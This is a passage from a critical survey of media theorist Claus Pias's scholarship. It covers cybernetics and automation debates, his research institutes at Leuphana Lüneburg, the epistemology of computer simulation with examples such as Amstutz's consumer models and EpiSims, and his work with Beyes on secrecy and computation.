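In *Blöde Sklaven oder lebhafte Artefakte?* (Müggenburg and Pias, 2014), Pias and his colleague Jan Müggenburg test these ideas on a dispute about work. They compare two groups that both appealed to cybernetics in the 1960s but wanted opposite things from machines. The English version, *Witless slaves or lively artifacts?* (2017), has a new opening about the prestige of prediction in fields such as architecture.

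The first group talked about "cybernation", a word probably coined in 1962 for automation by computers and feedback. Wiener had already compared the new machines to slaves and warned that they would cause unemployment far worse than in the 1930s. Others saw an opportunity. In 1964 a group of American journalists, economists and industrialists sent President Johnson a manifesto, *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that machines would soon produce more than enough and the problem would be how to share it. They called for a basic income and public housing.

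Müggenburg and Pias concentrate on Sir Leon Bagrit, a British computer manufacturer who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in the same year. Bagrit expected automation to take over whatever was robotic in people's lives, in the manager's office as well as the factory, rather than turn people into robots. People would be left with only the decisions that nobody could program, which he saw as the truly human part. Schools would have to prepare them for their new freedom, which they would spend on art, crafts, science and good works. He imagined millions of early pensioners living in retirement resorts, preferably in places like Devonshire or Cornwall.

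Müggenburg and Pias object that Bagrit treats routine as something external that a person can shed, when habits of body and mind may be part of what makes someone a self. They add that people trained for freedom could also develop new routines. They also argue that Bagrit has to dismiss thinking machines as "nonsense", because a computer that could think would also be able to do the work he reserves for human beings. He never argues that machines can't think, although cybernetics had made it an open question. Pias's published work approaches artificial intelligence through this history.

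The second group were building machines that would have been useless to Bagrit. Many of the group's members worked with von Foerster at his Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois. The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask, a guest there, agreed in 1962 that people would soon be free for creative work, but only if their surroundings became more like living things. He imagined an aircraft that, like a bird, changed its shape to suit the air.

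Ross Ashby, who had spoken about self-regulation at the 1952 Macy Conference, built a small box with two switches and two lamps for first-year students. He asked them to work out which switch positions lit which lamps. They always failed because each use of a switch also changed the box's hidden internal state, so the same switch could light a lamp once and leave it dark the next time. The box followed a fixed rule, but no one could work it out without opening the box.

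Von Foerster turned this into a theory in 1970. A "trivial" machine always gives the same output for the same input, so its behaviour is a simple function:

output = *f*(input)

In a "non-trivial" machine the output also depends on an internal state, and each operation can change that state:

output = *f*(input, state)

new state = *g*(input, state)

A non-trivial machine's output depends on its history, and someone who sees only its inputs and outputs cannot predict it. If its state stops changing, it becomes trivial. Von Foerster believed that people are non-trivial by nature and that modern societies trivialise them. He accused American schools of doing this to children, and behaviourist psychologists of doing it to rats by shutting them in boxes with only levers and food. Müggenburg and Pias conclude that he drew the important line in a different place from Bagrit. He put free people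 and free machines on one side and unfree people and unfree machines on the other, rather than separating free people from unfree machines.

The contrast is well documented, and it shows that Bagrit's circle borrowed the name of a science whose researchers were often trying to do something else. But a machine can be hard to predict without being free. Ashby's box follows fixed rules and surprises students only because they can't see inside it. Von Foerster also had no objection to predictable machines such as toasters, and he joked that a car which refuses to start in the morning has briefly revealed its non-trivial nature. He could have accepted most of Bagrit's factory, as long as nobody treated the people in it as predictable machines. Müggenburg and Pias come close to this point when they suggest that, for the dream of a world without work, it may not matter whether people see the machines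 as mindless or as similar to themselves.

They finish by warning historians not to treat cybernetics as a single movement with one aim, because researchers with very different styles of thought used the name. Hagner and Hörl similarly recommend looking beyond the famous founders and their theories. Pias himself does not always follow this advice. In the introduction to the English edition, published two years after the German essay, he again writes about one "cybernetic epistemology" that rests on the digital. That description fits von Neumann and McCulloch quite well, but it fits Pask's aircraft much less well.

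## What has he built and studied at Lüneburg?

When Pias moved to Lüneburg in 2010, Leuphana was making digital culture one of its main research fields, and he soon helped run four institutions there.

| Institution | What it is | Dates | Pias's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Culture and Aesthetics of Digital Media (ICAM) | A permanent university institute | Since 2010 | Professor; director from 2020 |
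| Media Cultures of Computer Simulation (MECS) | An institute for advanced study with DFG funding | 2012–2022 | Spokesperson and director |
| Centre for Digital Cultures (CDC) | A research centre that spans the faculties | In place by January 2013 | Director, with Timon Beyes |
| Digital Cultures Research Lab (DCRL) | A temporary project at the CDC | Probably from 2013 | Director |

The ICAM opened in the year Pias arrived and was the first institute of its kind in Germany, according to Leuphana University's *Millionen-Förderung* (2013). He may well have helped to found it, but its managing director from 2010 was Martin Warnke, whose field is cultural informatics (Leuphana University's *Institute of Culture and Aesthetics of Digital Media*, an entry in the university's research database). In Leuphana University's *Media Theory and Media History*, Pias's group places its work at the institute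 in the tradition of Foucault and Kittler. The group does not promise better technology, and it accepts some of the criticism that this tradition explained too much through technology.

MECS grew out of his research on simulation. The DFG approved it in October 2012, and it opened the following April and was planned to run for eight years. According to Leuphana University's *About MECS*, it had over four million euros for the first four years and was one of fourteen such institutes in Germany funded by the DFG. It invited scholars from the humanities, natural sciences and engineering for up to six months. They worked alongside two junior directors, three postdoctoral researchers and three doctoral students. The DFG's record, *Media Cultures of Computer Simulation*, lists Pias as spokesperson and Warnke as project head, and dates the project from 2012 to 2022.

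The CDC covers digital culture more broadly. In January 2013 the state of Lower Saxony promised more than three million euros over three years, from Volkswagen Foundation funds, to expand it. The university wanted to bring up to 30 younger researchers and 16 established experts to Lüneburg. The money was very probably for the DCRL, although the university's announcement did not use that name. Leuphana put its total funding for the field at more than 24 million euros. In 2017 it gave Pias its internal prize for fundraising, and a year later the DFG added about 1.4 million euros for four more projects. Leuphana University's *Leuphana erhält 1,4 Millionen Euro für Forschung zu Digitalen Kulturen* (2018) names Pias and Beyes, a sociologist of organisation, as the CDC's directors then.

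Pias's university profile still describes him as "currently" the director of MECS, the CDC and the DCRL, but this is out of date for MECS and the DCRL. The CDC's website, in Leuphana University's *Semester Programme of Events*, lists both as finished projects and links to a summer academy for 2026. The university used his title when it announced that academy, so he still has his chair. He probably still directs the ICAM too. The research database gives no end date for his directorship, but it gives none for Warnke's either, so the missing date proves little. The latest dated evidence that he directs the CDC is the announcement from 2018.

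### Between theory and experiment

Pias set out the questions behind MECS in his 2011 paper on the epistemology of computer simulation. Scientists can solve some equations exactly by hand, but usually not those for the weather or an epidemic. A computer instead approximates the answer in many small steps, much as Richardson did on his weather grid. Pias places the resulting knowledge beyond or "between" theory and experiment. He recalls that the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider compared simulation's effect on science to that of the printing press. Among thousands of books on simulation, Pias found only about a dozen essays on what kind of knowledge it produces.

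Pias proposes four hypotheses, and warns that they are exaggerated and meant to stimulate research. The first is that a model's performance is separate from its accuracy, so a model may imitate a system better if some of its physics is wrong. He takes his example from the philosophers Günter Küppers and Johannes Lenhard. Akio Arakawa, who built early models of the atmosphere at the University of California, Los Angeles, knew that friction turns the air's energy of motion into heat, but he assumed that this energy stayed constant. The assumption stopped instabilities from growing in the calculation, and the simulated atmosphere became stable like the real one. Arakawa could not derive the assumption from physics, and only the results of the simulation justified it.

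In a footnote, Pias thanks the physicist Marie Farge for telling him that the matter is less simple than Küppers and Lenhard make it look, and for assuring him that his argument is still correct. He does not explain the complication, but one possible complication is that when a program divides the atmosphere into grid cells, its approximations can create energy that no physical process supplied. A method that keeps total energy constant removes this error, and modellers can then add friction as a separate step. On this reading, Arakawa corrected a numerical error more than he falsified the physics. The example still shows that a working simulation needs techniques that physical theory alone does not provide, but this is a weaker claim than the one Pias makes.

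The second hypothesis is that specific rules replace general laws. Physicists traditionally took a general law and added the conditions of a particular case. Modellers must put a number or a simple rule into the program for every process, even those nobody fully understands, and they often find a suitable value by trying several. Pias compares this to playing. He thinks each simulation becomes a case study with its own rules, which might not carry over to another.

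His third hypothesis, that adequacy replaces proof, follows from this way of working. Modellers accept a simulation when it behaves like the real system, but a rival simulation with contrary rules may match that system just as closely. Pias is right about the practice, but he draws too sharp a contrast with an earlier age of proof. Experimenters never had proofs in the mathematical sense, and rival theories could fit the same data long before computers.

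Finally, Pias argues that simulation could not have succeeded without computer graphics, because nobody can take in its results as columns of figures. In 1967 Licklider described a modeller who watched a model's behaviour on an oscilloscope and turned a knob until the behaviour looked right. He wrote that equations on paper seemed lifeless by comparison. Pias adds that the pictures scientists show the public often differ considerably from those they use among themselves, so historians need to study both.

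### A shopper and a city

Pias tests these ideas on two simulations of human behaviour. The first belongs to the business games that the American Management Association began in the 1950s, after studying the war games of the US Naval War College. By the mid-1960s Arnold Amstutz was simulating consumers to find out how companies could influence their attitudes. He started with a chart that linked manufacturers, distributors, sellers and customers in a line, then added competitors, officials and feedback. For each box he had to decide what he knew and, as Pias stresses, what he did not need to know. In one curve, for example, the urge to buy rose steeply once a customer liked a product enough.

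A printout from April 1965 records week 117 in the life of simulated consumer no. 109, a suburban college graduate in New England. He notices some advertisements, talks to consumers 93, 104 and 117, then goes shopping and spends $38.50, although the salesman largely ignores him. Afterwards he tells his friends about it, and the program makes him forget so that he can become a customer again. Amstutz could read everything in the consumer's mind because he had programmed it. To check the model, researchers turned thousands of such stories into statistics and compared them with real market research.

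Amstutz had to keep his consumers in tables, and the program finished one person's week before it began the next person's. Meanwhile, the Norwegian computer scientists Ole-Johan Dahl and Kristen Nygaard were developing SIMULA, a programming language better suited to the task. A SIMULA programmer describes a "class", such as customers in general, which the running program uses as a template to create many individual customers with different incomes and habits. Rules attached to each customer determine how customers can act on one another. This is object-oriented programming, which later became standard far outside simulation. Dahl and Nygaard described all kinds of systems in terms of customers and stations, and Pias jokes that everything can look like people standing in line, just as everything looks like a nail to someone with a hammer.

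His second case is TranSims, a simulation of traffic in Portland, Oregon, from 1995. Its programmers used census data, street maps and timetables to create 1.6 million artificial inhabitants and 180,000 places for them to go. These "agents" drove to work, fetched children from school and tried to avoid traffic jams, sometimes causing new ones. Planners could see how a building site or a different traffic light would affect traffic. In Amstutz's time, modellers usually had to specify in advance how the parts of a system affected each other, whereas in TranSims traffic jams resulted from many individual decisions.

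After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers extended the program to epidemics and called it EpiSims. They released simulated smallpox at a university. The infected agents went about their ordinary lives for ten days before they fell ill, and the researchers compared mass vaccination with quarantine and with mixtures of the two. Nobody could do this as a real experiment, and tests on animals cannot show how a disease moves through a city. Foucault had associated smallpox with a style of government that calculates risks and changes people's surroundings, instead of locking people up or watching each of them. Pias regards EpiSims as a way to try out this style of government. He describes no case in which officials acted on its results, so his example shows only what such a government could test.

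The same two cases had appeared in his 2009 essay on games and simulations, where they help to explain an accident in the online game *World of Warcraft*. In September 2005 a new character infected players with a deadly disease. They carried it back to crowded areas, and the company's attempt at quarantine failed. Two epidemiologists later suggested using such games as laboratories, since real players might react less predictably than programmed agents. Pias asked why a game could serve as a model of an epidemic. He answered that games and scientific simulations share a history in object-oriented programming and agent-based models. He did not claim that all simulations are games, but he urged scholars of games to study both, not only games sold for entertainment.

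### Can a simulation replace an experiment?

Philosophers disagree about how far simulation differs from experiment. Eckhart Arnold, a philosopher at the University of Stuttgart, distinguished the two sharply in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments* (2011), which appeared in the same year as Pias's paper. He argues that a simulation can only produce what its premises already imply, and that it therefore belongs to theory and is not a third way of doing science. He opposes Küppers, Lenhard, Fritz Rohrlich and Eric Winsberg, among others, and Pias relies on all four.

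Arnold grants that simulations and experiments look alike. In both, researchers intervene, check for errors and can be surprised by the results. He also accepts that chemists sometimes learn more about a reaction from a calculation than from a measurement, because they know the laws of quantum mechanics well and cannot easily observe the process. But he argues that only an experiment can supply new empirical data, work directly on the thing under study, or test a fundamental theory. An experimenter can learn about gravity by swinging a real pendulum, whereas a programmer has to write the law of gravity into a simulated one and so cannot use it to find out whether that law is true. Arnold worries that scientists who think of simulations as experiments will check them against the world too rarely.

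Pias's examples support Arnold on this point. Amstutz's simulated consumers needed market research, and Pias mentions that military modellers compared simulated machine-gun fire with the pattern of hits on real shooting ranges. EpiSims is harder to check because nobody can release smallpox to test it, so its users rely on older data and their existing assumptions about people's habits. This reliance is a reason to trust EpiSims less rather than to treat it as a new kind of evidence.

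Still, the two men are partly answering different questions. Arnold asks what justifies a result, while Pias asks how scientists' work changes when they spend their days adjusting models. A result can follow from a program's premises even though nobody could have foreseen it, which is all Pias needs to show that simulation has changed research. Arnold's objections are more effective against Pias's stronger claim that simulation has created a new kind of knowledge between theory and experiment.

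At the end of the paper, Pias extends his argument to criticism of science. Critics had long shown that facts depend on instruments, institutions and choices. The sociologist Bruno Latour, who had done much of this work himself, later worried that opponents of climate science were using the same arguments. Pias replies that the assumptions and limits of simulations are already acknowledged, so exposing them no longer counts as criticism. He adds that Latour's actor-network theory, which treats both people and things as agents, could only have arisen in an age of simulation. The theory's resemblance to simulation is striking, but Pias offers little evidence that one influenced the other. His best story is about Ernst von Glasersfeld, who worked on computer translation before he founded the philosophy of radical constructivism, and Pias himself introduces it as "perhaps not an apocryphal anecdote".

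### From simulation to secrecy

For its second phase, MECS planned to move its focus from the sciences to society. A Leuphana University document on the group gives the plan's three main themes: politics, time and materials. Simulations help governments define problems as well as solve them, and 3D printers can turn a simulated design straight into an object. According to the plan, forecasters used to estimate what was likely from past data, but simulations calculate a whole range of possible futures. Because these scenarios then stand for everything that could happen, having many of them can leave a society with the impression that it has no alternative.

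The planners also wondered whether such decisions might be "postmodern arcana", an expression they credited to Pias. An *arcanum* is a secret, and Pias had been writing about secrecy with Beyes since *Transparenz und Geheimnis* ("Transparency and Secrecy") (Beyes and Pias, 2014). *The Media Arcane* (Beyes and Pias, 2019), their fullest treatment of the subject, starts from Tom McCarthy's novel *Satin Island*, whose hero works on a huge project that neither he nor his colleagues understand.

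Beyes and Pias revive an old distinction between two kinds of secret. A *secretum* is something that people hide and that someone can betray, such as the details of Google's algorithms. A *mysterium* cannot be betrayed because nobody can know it. Before the modern age, people could see what a ruler decided but regarded the wisdom behind the decision as unfathomable. In modern science and politics, people treated every secret as something to uncover, and only the future remained truly unknown. Beyes and Pias believe that computer prediction is now closing off that open future, while computers themselves become the new mystery. The fear of losing an open future also appears in Pias's work on cybernetics.

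Beyes and Pias use climate models as their main example. These programs contain millions of lines of code, often poorly documented, and scientists add to the older layers without rewriting them. Even where anyone can read the code, the scientists involved cannot follow all of it. Beyes and Pias conclude that people have to accept the results "as an act of faith". They see the same happening with artificial intelligence, and mention attempts to found an "artificial neuroscience" that would reconstruct how neural networks reach their decisions. They also compare "likes" on social media with the rituals of late medieval assemblies, in which people confirmed an order without debating it.

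The distinction is useful because it explains why publishing a program's code may not help the public to judge it. But the comparison with faith goes too far, because people can test a model in a way that a king's subjects could not test his wisdom. In his third hypothesis, Pias already describes how people can assess a model without fully understanding it, by comparing its behaviour with the real system. Climate scientists also compare their models with one another, in an international project that the MECS planners mention. Beyes and Pias object that nobody can experiment with the climate, but astronomers can't experiment with stars either, and they still give up theories whose predictions fail.

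### After MECS

Beyes has co-edited all the recent books in Pias's university profile. The best known is probably *The Oxford Handbook of Media, Technology, and Organization Studies*, which they edited with Robin Holt. Catalogues date it to 2019 or 2020. Leuphana University dates the 538-page book to February 2020 but the editors' own chapter, "By Means of Which", to December 2019, most likely because the chapter appeared online first. A 2021 volume covers the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's time at a court in Lüneburg and the origins of his systems theory. Ten years earlier, Pias had remarked that computing students have no trouble reading Luhmann. The newest book in the profile, *Proof of Stake* (2023), is an exhibition catalogue about technology and claims to ownership.

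From July 2021 to May 2025 Pias also co-led a project on social scoring, the rating of people's behaviour by governments or companies. The team, funded by Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research, compared China's social credit system with scoring in the West. He and Warnke worked on the part about data infrastructure.

His main continuing commitment outside the university's own teaching is a summer academy with Stanford, which he and Beyes have run on Leuphana's side since 2019. According to Leuphana University's *Stanford–Leuphana Summer Academy (SLSA)*, up to 20 students, mostly doctoral students, spend five days with five to eight established scholars, alternately at Stanford and in Germany. The 2021 meeting, on the technologies of bureaucracy, took place online in December. The academy did not meet in 2025.

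The academy returned in June 2026 for a week in Berlin, with Pias on the core faculty. Its subject, according to Leuphana University's *Stanford-Leuphana Summer Academy 2026*, was how and why scholars divide history into periods. The question bears on Pias's own work, since he has written of an "epoch of simulation" and dated a new order of time to the cybernetics of the 1940s. The organisers warned that scholars who propose new periods, or try to do without periods, often overlook how much they still depend on the old habit of dividing time into them.
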